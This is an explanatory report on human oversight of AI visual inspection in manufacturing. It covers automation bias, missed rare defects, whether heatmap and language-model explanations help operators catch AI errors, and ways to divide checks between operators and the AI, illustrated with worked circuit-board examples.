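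Half the participants had only to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right one. Those with the extra step made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also changed fewer figures that had been right. The extra work therefore made people more willing to accept the AI's figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants showed no clear change.

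Among the about 1,200 participants who had answered a survey on AI a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. This is a correlation, since attitudes cannot be assigned at random. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which is some evidence against the idea that people quickly come to trust a reliable system.

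The kind of error made the largest difference to how often participants caught it. They caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when they had to apply the reporting rules to see that a figure was wrong. In quality work, an error of this last kind might be a solder joint that looks neat but fails the customer's limit on solder coverage.

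The experiment by Beck and colleagues shows what makes people correct an AI more or less often. It does not show how many errors they would have caught without one, because every group worked with AI suggestions. It also used online workers with no special knowledge of emissions reporting.

Their result about effort complicates the advice to ask operators for a reason whenever they override the AI. When the AI has flagged a board, having to type a reason makes operators more tempted to confirm a false alarm, which is usually the less serious mistake. When they recheck boards that the AI passed, the extra work makes them more tempted to let a missed defect through. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections. A factory could similarly let the operator reject a board with one click and have someone else write the report.

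### Experts on their own ground

The strongest evidence of automation bias may exaggerate the problem for skilled staff. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who often want to finish quickly and had no stake in the task. Another two used people with relevant training but gave them a task unlike their own work.

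Three studies that tested experts on realistic tasks from their own field found much weaker bias. The four studies that found little or no bias also used experts on such tasks. The breakdown of the studies that found bias adds up to ten rather than nine, and the review did not test expertise separately from other differences. Still, the pattern gives some reason to expect less bias from an experienced inspector than from a student or an online worker.

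Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that people may look only at the areas the AI has highlighted, because searching images is tiring. This risk applies directly to inspection. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which testers looked for visual faults in video games. They were more accurate with AI help but did worse when the AI's descriptions or verdicts were wrong. Giving them detailed background knowledge reduced some of the harm. Explanations from the AI may also help, and researchers have tested them with Siemens factory workers.

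In a trial at a kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey, operators looked at the product 82% less often when an AI checked it first, according to eye-tracking measurements (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026). *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* describes the system, in which a camera on a robotic arm films cooker hoods, an AI model marks suspected faults, and an operator checks every marked area. The time for a quality check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators also reported less mental demand.

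Fewer human checks are a benefit if the AI finds nearly every fault. The model was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms, but accuracy does not measure how many faults it missed. The trial's four performance indicators covered mental workload, performance and job satisfaction, efficiency, and checking time. None of them counts the faulty hoods that pass inspection, so the cell could meet all its targets while more faulty hoods left the factory.

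### Defects too rare to expect

People miss more defects when defects are rare, even when they work without an AI or a partner. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues first showed it in a search task. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

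The effect also appears among experts doing their own work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. They spread these over nine months so that cancers remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers.

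The two conditions differed in setting as well as prevalence, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory. Motivation is unlikely to explain the results, though, because radiologists would presumably be more careful with patients they believe to be real. Even experts, who may be less likely to follow bad advice, still seem to miss more problems when problems are rare.

When defects are rare, inspectors miss more of them, mostly because they raise their threshold for how suspicious a spot must look before they count it as a defect. This threshold is much like the one in the board line's software. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses, even if the inspector can tell good joints from bad ones as well as before.

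*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in an analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

The average may be somewhat too high, because small studies tended to report the most extreme effects. The shift was also larger in experiments where people were told after each image whether they had been right, feedback that few workplaces give. But the radiologists in ordinary screening still missed 30% without this feedback.

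Raising the threshold is a sensible response to experience. Suppose an operator rechecks the boards that the AI passed, finds 84% of the defective ones and wrongly stops 1% of the good ones. Each day the operator would stop 4 defective boards and 97 good ones. After a few weeks in which 23 out of 24 stops were wrong, most people would start to pass doubtful joints.

Attention plays a part too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for rare and common targets. As the title indicates, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Their finding fits the suggestion that people following the robot searched the boards without taking in what they saw.

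### Rechecking the boards the AI passed

The AI on the board line passes 9,707 boards a day, of which 5 are defective. The first two estimates below assume that someone rechecks all 9,707 boards, and they use the two detection rates from the robot experiment. The last row uses an invented rate to show what happens if defects are harder to detect when they are rare.

| Second check of the 9,707 boards | Defective boards found | Escapes a day |
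|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| 84% detection, as for people working alone | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 66% detection, as for people following the robot | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 40% detection, an invented rate | 2 | 3 |

Over 250 working days, the difference between 84% and 66% means about 225 more defective boards reach customers. Even at 66%, the recheck stops two thirds of the defective boards in this group from reaching customers. The table excludes any defective boards that the AI flagged and the operator wrongly cleared.

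Both experimental rates are probably too high for this job. In the robot experiment, about one image in four contained a defect. Among the boards that the AI passes, only about one in 1,940 is defective, because the AI has already removed nearly all the defective ones. A better AI would make the operator's task harder. If it missed only one defective board a day, the operator would have to search almost 10,000 boards to find it.

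Few experiments have used targets as rare as one in 1,940, or about 0.05%. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and the threshold shifted further as targets became rarer. The closest evidence comes from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013), which used data from a smartphone game in which players search luggage for forbidden items. It describes the detection of extremely rare items as "disturbingly poor". *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports about 200 million trials. A data set of that size makes chance an unlikely explanation, although players of a phone game are not inspectors.

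The recheck would also take nearly 30 hours of work a day, or almost four full shifts, at the students' pace of 11 seconds per board. At 66% detection, that is 9 hours for each defective board found. Defects are much easier to find among the 293 flagged boards, because about one in three is defective. If the operator is wrongly passing 5 defective boards a day from that group, better checking there might prevent as many escapes in a small fraction of the time.

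If the factory does recheck passed boards, the remedy depends on why people miss defects. Hiding the AI's results should reduce automation bias. Recording what each person finds, and telling them it is recorded, should reduce loafing, but neither step will make defects less rare. The order of the checks may also matter. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found fewer misses when people searched before seeing the computer's marks.

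People's tendency to miss rare targets is difficult to counteract. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that did not remove the effect, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, filming them as they searched, and making them wait before answering. Becker and colleagues had more success when they mixed images with known targets into the search and told people afterwards where the target was, which improved detection of the real targets. Airports do something similar when they project pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

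The improvement depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. When people searched for two kinds of letter, they got better mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often among the planted images. So a factory that plants only boards with missing components should not expect its operators to get better at noticing thin solder.

Planted boards would also let the factory measure its detection rate. If it added 10 known defective boards to the recheck each day and removed them afterwards, it would have 200 results after 20 working days. If the true detection rate were 66%, those results would estimate it to within about 7 percentage points. The estimate would apply only while the planting continued, because the extra boards raise the share of defective ones from one in 1,940 to about one in 650. It would also be too high if the planted faults were easier to see than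 the ones the AI actually misses.

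## Do explanations help people find the AI's mistakes?

So far, the operator on the board line has had only a picture and a flag. Many inspection systems also show an explanation, usually a heatmap that colours the parts of the picture that led to the AI's decision. A language model that classifies deviations writes a paragraph of reasons instead.

An explanation may let people check the AI's verdict, in which case they should accept more of its correct verdicts and reject more of its wrong ones. Or it may only make the verdict more convincing, in which case they will accept more of both kinds. People can make more correct decisions either way. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations tend to raise trust whether or not the AI is right, so people who are less accurate than the AI often do better just by trusting it more. Researchers have to look separately at the cases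 the AI got wrong to find out whether people are checking its verdicts.

### How a heatmap is made

Most heatmaps come from feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. In the simplest method, occlusion, software covers one patch of the picture with a grey square, runs the model again and records how much the fault score changes, then repeats this for the other patches. Suppose board 04127's score drops from 0.62 to 0.20 when the software covers the flux residue at contact 14. That patch gets an importance of 0.42 and a bright colour on the heatmap.

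Occlusion can overcount when two things matter together. Suppose a shadow beside the contact also affects the score:

| Visible to the model | Fault score |
|---|---:|
| Neither residue nor shadow | 0.10 |
| Shadow only | 0.20 |
| Residue only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.62 |

Occlusion gives the residue 0.42 and the shadow 0.22, which add up to more than the 0.52 there is to explain. SHAP, a method borrowed from game theory, adds the features in every possible order and averages the change each one makes:

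*SHAP value of the residue = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.62 − 0.20) = 0.36*

The shadow gets 0.16 by the same calculation, and the two values add up to exactly 0.52. A real picture has too many patches to try every order, so software estimates the values from a sample.

LIME, another common method, makes many copies of the picture with different patches hidden, runs the model on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the model's scores. Each patch's weight measures its importance. The sum approximates the model only for pictures similar to the original.

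All these methods show where in the image the model reacted, but not what it reacted to. Contact 14 would be highlighted whether the model was responding to thin solder, residue or an unfamiliar colour. The result also depends on what replaces the hidden patch, since the model's training images may not have included anything like a grey square. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that such methods can disagree with one another and do not always reflect the underlying model. This also matters for record-keeping, because a draft European rule would require medicines makers to record the features behind a model's decisions.

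### Siemens workers with and without heatmaps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes the main factory experiment. It took place at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021, so the AI it used is old by current standards. The 48 workers each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Of the 200 boards, 28 had missing, wrong or faulty components.

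Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. The researchers randomly chose 26 of the workers to see a heatmap as well. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved. A worker who approved every board would score 50%.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
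|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Detection rate | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |

The heatmap improved balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). It did not slow workers down, as both groups took about five seconds per picture. Workers with heatmaps followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones, as one would expect if they were checking the predictions.

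Siemens workers who saw only the AI's score did worse than the AI would have done alone, even though they also had a reference picture and an average of nearly 12 years' experience. They did worse mostly because they overruled correct predictions.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether explanations help people find the AI's mistakes, because the AI made so few. According to a supplement by Senoner and colleagues, it was wrong on only 5 of the 200 boards, with three false alarms and two missed defects. Based on the published averages, a worker with the score alone made about 13 mistakes and a worker with the heatmap about 3. Of the roughly 10 mistakes avoided, only about 0.5 came from catching AI errors. The rest came from overruling the AI less often when it was right.

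Workers with the heatmap caught 93.0% of defects, about the same as the AI's 92.9%. The same averages imply that workers with the score alone approved about 17% of the defective boards the AI had correctly flagged, and workers with the heatmap about 7%. At those rates, the operator on the board line would approve about 16 of the 95 flagged defective boards a day with the score alone, or about 7 with the heatmap, in addition to the 5 that the AI misses. The operator could approve more flagged defective boards than this, because the operator sees far more false alarms than the Siemens workers did, for whom 26 of the AI's 29 flags were right.

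The Siemens heatmap was also an unusually direct explanation. The AI scored each new picture by its similarity to stored pictures of faultless boards, and the heatmap coloured the areas that differed most. The workers could not see how the score was produced, but an engineer could have explained it to them. A heatmap for a deep neural network summarises a calculation that is much harder to understand.

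### Radiologists with and without heatmaps

In a second experiment in 2024, Senoner and colleagues gave 113 radiologists in the United States 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed lung lesions. This AI was a deep neural network, and its heatmaps came from GradCAM, which uses the network's internal signals to estimate which regions of an image most affected the output.

| | Score alone | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
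|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Detection rate | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Balanced accuracy rose again because the radiologists raised fewer false alarms; they found no more lesions than before. With heatmaps, they followed more of the AI's correct predictions but also more of its wrong ones, so the heatmaps seem to have made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right.

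The contrast with Siemens may be due to chance. The AI was wrong on only five of the X-rays, so the drop from 57.7% to 50.8% means that every three radiologists with heatmaps missed about one more wrong prediction between them. All 113 radiologists saw the same five images, so recruiting more radiologists would have made the percentages more precise but would not have shown whether five other images would give the same result.

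If the difference is real, experience probably doesn't explain it, since both groups averaged more than 13 years in their jobs. In a repeat of the factory task with online workers, heatmaps raised the detection rate by 11.3 percentage points, about as much as for the Siemens staff. Time pressure probably doesn't explain the difference either, since the radiologists had up to 42 seconds per image and used about 10.

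A better explanation may be that the Siemens workers could check the highlighted area against a reference, while the radiologists could not. A worker could compare the bright spot with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component was missing or dust had caused the alarm. A radiologist has no faultless picture of the same patient's chest, and so has only the same ambiguous shadow to judge, now with a colour suggesting it is important.

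The Siemens heatmap may also have helped with defects the AI missed. A small fault might barely lower the score for the whole board but still stand out in a map of differences. GradCAM shows what the network found relevant to a lesion, so it helps little if the network overlooked the lesion. The choice among methods like GradCAM probably mattered less. Senoner and colleagues made heatmaps of eight X-rays with two other methods, and the resulting maps had average correlations of 0.92 and 0.63 with the GradCAM maps.

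Other research is equally mixed. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports both positive and negative effects from explanations and displays of uncertainty. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute such contradictions to vague task descriptions, experiments without a realistic context, and too little testing with the people who would use the system. The two experiments by Senoner and colleagues avoid most of these faults, but their results still differ, so the remaining differences between tasks must matter a lot.

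### Help from the start or as a later check

The effect of an explanation may also depend on whether people have already formed their own view. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) studied eight professionals who mark arousals, or brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain activity, breathing and other signals. In some sessions they had the AI's suggestions from the start. In others they first marked the recording alone, then reviewed it with the suggestions as a quality-control step.

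Each arrangement had a version with explanations and one without. The explanations included the AI's confidence at each moment and the signals that influenced each suggestion. Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of real events found with the share of marked events that are real. They divided the joint score of the person and AI by the AI's own score on the same recording.

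When help came as a later check, the ratio was about 30% higher with explanations than without them. When help came from the start, the difference was about 8% and could easily have been chance. But each of the four arrangements used a different recording, the same one for every participant, so the recordings may account for part of the effect. The ratio divides by the AI's own score, which in the later check was lower on the recording with explanations (0.66) than on the one without (0.75), and this makes the ratio with explanations larger. Before that division, the scores were 0.59 with explanations and 0.52 without, a difference of about 13%.

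A bigger problem is that the researchers took the right answers from the clinic whose data had trained the AI, so moving closer to the AI tended to count as improvement. They also built a consensus from the participants' unaided marks and the clinic's annotations. Measured against this consensus, the average F1 score stayed at 0.57 after a later check with the AI.

After the check, people found 84% of the consensus events, up from 69%, but the share of their marks that were right fell from 51% to 44%. They added many of the AI's suggestions, generally more when they had explanations, and deleted very few of their own marks. Kraft and colleagues conclude that, on average, people could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its wrong ones. However, the consensus is a weak standard because the experts agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

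All eight participants nevertheless said the explanations helped them validate the AI's suggestions. On a ten-point scale, they rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own manual work at 8.4. One participant said the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly, although only 35% of its marks matched the consensus. After the later check, this person had found 75 of the 76 consensus events but had also made 236 marks that did not match the consensus. In a session without explanations, the same person looked only where the AI had made a suggestion and finished in five minutes.

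The later check did bring total counts closer to the clinic's, which matters because doctors base their diagnosis on the number of arousals per hour. It reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points, while explanations made no clear difference. The later check also took longer. The median session lasted 66 minutes with explanations and 38 without, compared with 36 and 18 when the AI helped from the start. Six of the eight participants preferred having the AI from the start.

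One explanation gave reason to question the model as a whole. This chart of the signals that mattered most across all suggestions ranked breathing and pulse highest, whereas the scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in brain activity. Ziadeh and Knoche call this a global explanation, as opposed to a local one about a single decision. A quality manager might want to see such a chart before approving a model. The chart could still mislead, because Kraft and colleagues had to choose a stand-in for "no signal" and warn that their choice may distort the results for some signals.

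### When the explanation is wrong

Nobody knows the true explanation for most real models, so Baer and colleagues invented an AI whose rule they knew. It sorted line charts into two classes by a pattern at a known place in each chart. They showed 200 people heatmaps that overlapped with that place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more.

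People shown heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct predicted the AI's decisions less accurately than people shown fully correct ones. Predictions were no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the decisions well but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

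People's ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. An operator with poor heatmaps may therefore feel as well informed as one with good ones. Asking operators whether they find the heatmaps useful won't reveal that the heatmaps are poor.

Wrong explanations can also do harm when people have some knowledge of their own. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially if they were not experts. Spitzer and colleagues ran a similar test with architectural styles and found that people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse afterwards, when they worked without the AI. A factory that trains new inspectors with heatmaps could be teaching them to repeat the model's mistakes.

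Language models can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged AI answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers chose questions that the participants could understand but would rarely be able to solve. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. The table's figures for wrong answers are derived from the published results.

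| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues found that an argument for the AI's answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by 5. They also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanation. These figures support a milder claim than their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them.

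Only the arguments for and against raised acceptance of right answers while noticeably lowering acceptance of wrong ones. This is the desired pattern, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 6 points could easily be chance. A medicines plant could try this with little effort by asking its model for the best case that a deviation is minor and the best case that it is not. The specialist would then at least have two sets of claims to compare with the batch record.

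### Checking against something other than the AI

An explanation lets people verify a verdict when it points them to evidence they can judge themselves, quickly enough that they will do it. An inspector can check "component missing here" if they can see the place and know what belongs there. A specialist can check a reason that cites a page of the batch record if they also know the limit that applies. An explanation mostly persuades people if it offers only the model's confidence, a coloured area with nothing to compare it with, or a fluent argument they lack the knowledge to test.

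A heatmap can help an operator inspect a board even if it doesn't accurately show how the model works. If it marks a joint with too little solder, the operator can reject the board even if the model reacted to a shadow beside the joint. But an engineer investigating why the model keeps failing on one type of board needs an accurate explanation, and a heatmap that helped the operator may mislead the engineer.

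Explanations help least with the 9,707 boards a day that the AI passes. When the AI flags a board, the operator can examine the suspicious spot, but verifying "no fault found" means inspecting the whole board. A blank heatmap may discourage the operator from doing so. A map of differences from a faultless board could still reveal something that didn't show up in the score, which is a good reason to prefer such maps where boards are nearly identical.

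A factory can test its own heatmaps in two steps. First, it can ask inspectors to outline the faults on a set of defective boards and measure how often the heatmap marks the same place. Then it can mix boards the AI judged wrongly with boards it judged correctly, and have operators judge them with and without heatmaps. The set should include many more AI errors than the five in each of Senoner's experiments. With 100 errors judged in each condition, a rise from 50% to 70% in the share that operators overrule would probably be distinguishable from chance, while a rise to 55% would not.

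## How should checks be divided between the person and the AI?

An explanation can help only with boards that somebody looks at, and on the board line the operator looks at fewer than 3% of them. The factory could send the operator more boards, choose different ones, or ask for the operator's judgement before showing the AI's result. The table compares five ways of dividing the work. Its times are based on five seconds per board, the pace of the Siemens workers in the heatmap experiment, and would more than double at the students' pace of 11 seconds.

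| Arrangement | Boards a person views each day | Time | Escapes among the AI's five misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operator judges every board before seeing the AI's result | 10,000 | 13.9 hours | 0.8 |
| Operator reviews flagged boards only | 293 | 24 minutes | 5 |
| Operator reviews every board with the AI's result on screen | 10,000 | 13.9 hours | 1.7 |
| Operator reviews flagged and "undecided" boards | 593 | 49 minutes | 1.6 |
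| AI decides alone; an inspector audits 100 passed boards | 100 | 8 minutes | 5 |

The last column assumes that, on the boards they check, the operator finds 84% of the defects the AI missed, or 66% when the screen shows that the AI has passed the board. Both rates come from the robot experiment and are probably too high for defects this rare. The column leaves out defective boards that the AI flags and the operator wrongly clears.

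### Judging before seeing the AI's result

An operator who judges first can catch the AI's missed defects and false alarms, and the AI can catch the operator's mistakes. However, the operator must look at all 10,000 boards, and any board on which the two disagree needs another look. If the operator wrongly rejects 1% of sound boards, the two will disagree about 310 times a day.

*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compared security inspectors with a detection model on 33,819 images, using another expert's verdict as the standard. The model caught 840 items that the inspectors had cleared, and the inspectors caught 339 that the model had cleared, so using both would catch more than using either alone. But the model also rejected 4,473 images that the inspectors had rightly cleared, so stopping everything that either one rejects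 would cause many false alarms.

Someone therefore has to settle the disagreements, and two experiments with clinicians suggest that the person who judged first may do this badly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists judged which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. When the AI flagged a finding, those who judged first agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image. After seeing the AI's verdicts, the eight who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate than either group.

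In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) played 40 heart recordings to 48 physicians and final-year medical students. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings and none of the last ten, and participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. On the last ten, participants who made a judgement before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The 52% group's initial judgements had not become significantly less accurate, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer.

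Only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. The researchers had told them all that it was 96% accurate, which may have led them to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Few real systems would fail so completely within 40 cases, but such a collapse should also have been easier to notice than a gradual decline.

A safer arrangement keeps the first judgement on record and sends disagreements to a separate review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a breast-screening service in Aberdeen that did this. Two people read each woman's mammograms without seeing the AI's opinion. Among 10,889 women, the AI picked out 1,345 whom the readers had not called back. Arbiters reviewed those cases, called back 55 women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106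 the readers had found. The extra review added 6% to the reading work. Without follow-up data, the researchers cannot yet say how many cancers both the readers and the AI missed.

About 1% of the women had cancer, which is close to the defect rate on the board line. A factory that already inspects every item by hand could add an AI in the same way with little extra work, but the board line would have to pay for nearly two more shifts a day.

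### Reviewing the flagged boards, or all of them

Reviewing only the 293 flagged boards takes about 24 minutes and lets the operator catch the AI's 198 false alarms, but none of its five misses. This estimate assumes that a glance at each picture is enough. If the operator had to examine every flagged board under a microscope for two minutes, the review would take almost ten hours. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a German car plant where operators had to inspect a machine each time software warned of a coming breakdown. So many warnings were false that the operators began to collect them and choose which to check first.

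Extending the review to the 9,707 passed boards adds about 13.5 hours. An operator who has the AI's result on screen can still catch both kinds of error, but the robot experiment suggests that they will find fewer of the missed defects than someone working alone. This approach takes about as long as judging first, so it makes sense mainly when the AI is much more accurate than the person. On the findings that radiologists rarely dispute, Fogliato's participants who saw the AI's verdicts from the start were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for those who judged first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its verdicts from the start were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who judged first. The gain from seeing the verdicts early therefore outweighs the loss by more as the AI gets more accurate.

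Breast-screening services have saved work by cutting second readings. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the AI's risk score decided whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, this reduced reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Cancers found between screenings, the nearest equivalent to escapes, fell by 12%, though that could be chance. De Vries and colleagues simulated a similar rule, in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman needed no further tests. This reduced reading work by 37% without missing any of the cancers that the two readers had found.

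These results give little support for leaving passed boards unchecked, because a person still read every mammogram at least once.

### An "undecided" band

The AI could also send the operator the boards it is unsure about. *Managing human-AI collaborations within Industry 5.0 scenarios via knowledge graphs* describes a plastics-moulding line where an operator is asked to double-check parts when the AI rejects them or has low confidence. *Annex 22*, a draft rule on AI in medicines manufacture from PIC/S, an association of inspectorates, suggests that manufacturers consider an "undecided" result when a model's confidence is very low.

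Suppose the board line marks as undecided the 300 passed boards with the highest fault scores, from 0.30 up to the threshold of 0.50, and that four of the five missed defects are among them. Reviewing them takes 25 minutes. At 84% detection, the operator misses 0.64 of the four on average, and the fifth escapes because nobody looks at it:

*escapes = 4 × (1 − 0.84) + 1 ≈ 1.6*

This works about as well as rechecking all 9,707 passed boards with the AI's result on screen, but takes about 3% of the work. If the operator treats "undecided" as almost a pass and finds only 66% of the defects in the band, 2.4 defective boards escape. If the band holds only one of the five missed defects, 4.2 escape even at 84% detection. The board that failed in the customer's machine scored 0.31, so it would have fallen just inside the band, but a board with the same defect and a score of 0.02 would have gone straight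 to release.

The band therefore depends on calibration, which means that a model's stated probabilities match actual defect rates. Of the boards that a calibrated model gives a 10% chance of being defective, about 10% are. In the example, only 4 of the 300 undecided boards (1.3%) are defective, so their scores of 0.30 to 0.50 are clearly not calibrated probabilities. The scores may still rank the boards usefully, but the factory has to set the band's limits from test results.

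Calibration on average is not enough. A model that gave every board on the line a 1% chance of being defective would be right on average and useless for choosing which boards to review. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, examine a standard rule for handing a case to a person:

*hand over if the person's chance of being right > the AI's chance of being right*

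They prove that the system applying this rule must be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where the person is better. The rule also treats all errors as equally bad. In the undecided band, passing every board is right 98.7% of the time. A 25-minute review by an operator with 84% detection and 1% false alarms raises that only to 98.8%. The review is worth the time only because an escape costs far more than a second look at a good board.

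Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot choose the right cases to send to a person when that person relies on information the AI cannot observe. For example, an operator may know that the line just switched to a new batch of solder paste, while the AI has only pictures of the boards. The operator therefore also needs a way to pull boards for inspection that the AI did not send. Herrmann describes a similar maintenance workflow, in which either sensor data or the operator's own observation can start an investigation.

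Confident errors are most likely when a fault looks unlike anything in the training data. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira et al., 2026) describes a system in development for Philips shavers that estimates its own uncertainty and sends doubtful units to a person. When the researchers raised the number of training images per fault type from 100 to 500, one model's accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 9 to 25 percentage points. The test used only 24 images, so both changes could be due to chance, but a factory that measured only accuracy would have missed the wider gap.

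The order of the steps in the shaver system creates another gap. A first model accepts every unit that looks normal enough, and only the rest go to the model that estimates uncertainty. If the first model misses a fault, the unit skips the uncertainty estimate and cannot be flagged as doubtful.

A factory can test a score band using boards with defects that the AI missed but customer returns or later electrical tests revealed. If 40 of 50 such boards had scores inside the band, the true share of missed defects inside it would probably be between 67% and 89%. This estimate may be too high, because returns and electrical tests don't reveal every kind of fault.

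If each board gets a single score, an "undecided" band contains exactly the extra boards that a lower threshold would flag. The label still matters, because if the screen showed "fault" for another 300 boards a day and 296 of them had no fault, the operator would soon stop trusting it.

### Letting the AI decide and auditing samples

If nobody reviews individual boards, all 198 false alarms go to repair or scrap and all five missed defects leave the factory. An inspector who audits 100 passed boards a day spends about eight minutes a day on them and, at an 84% detection rate, finds a defective one about every 23 days. Audits therefore give the factory some information about the process but rarely stop a defective board.

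Even as a measurement, it is imprecise. Tan gives a rule of thumb for samples without any faults:

*upper limit on the fault rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of items checked (95% confidence)*

After 20 working days without finding a defect, the factory will have checked 2,000 boards and can say that fewer than about 0.15% of passed boards are defective, or 15 a day, which is three times the expected number. If the inspector misses 16% of the defects in the sample, the limit rises to about 17 a day. Both limits hold only if the model and the mix of boards stay the same.

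For high-volume manufacturing, legal guidance in the National Law Review often favors having people monitor the AI and step in when necessary, because approving every decision would cancel out the time saved. It also calls for emergency shutdown and a full audit trail when an AI acts alone. Monitoring may suit cosmetic faults or faults that a later electrical test will find, but it is harder to defend when the next chance to find a fault is in the customer's machine.

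Unlike a review of the undecided band, a random audit includes some boards that the AI passed with confidence. Reviewers on the board line could check the flagged boards, the undecided boards and 100 random boards from the rest in about 58 minutes a day. On these figures, that is the best use of review time, provided that most of the AI's misses fall inside the undecided band.

### Rating the risk of a missed defect

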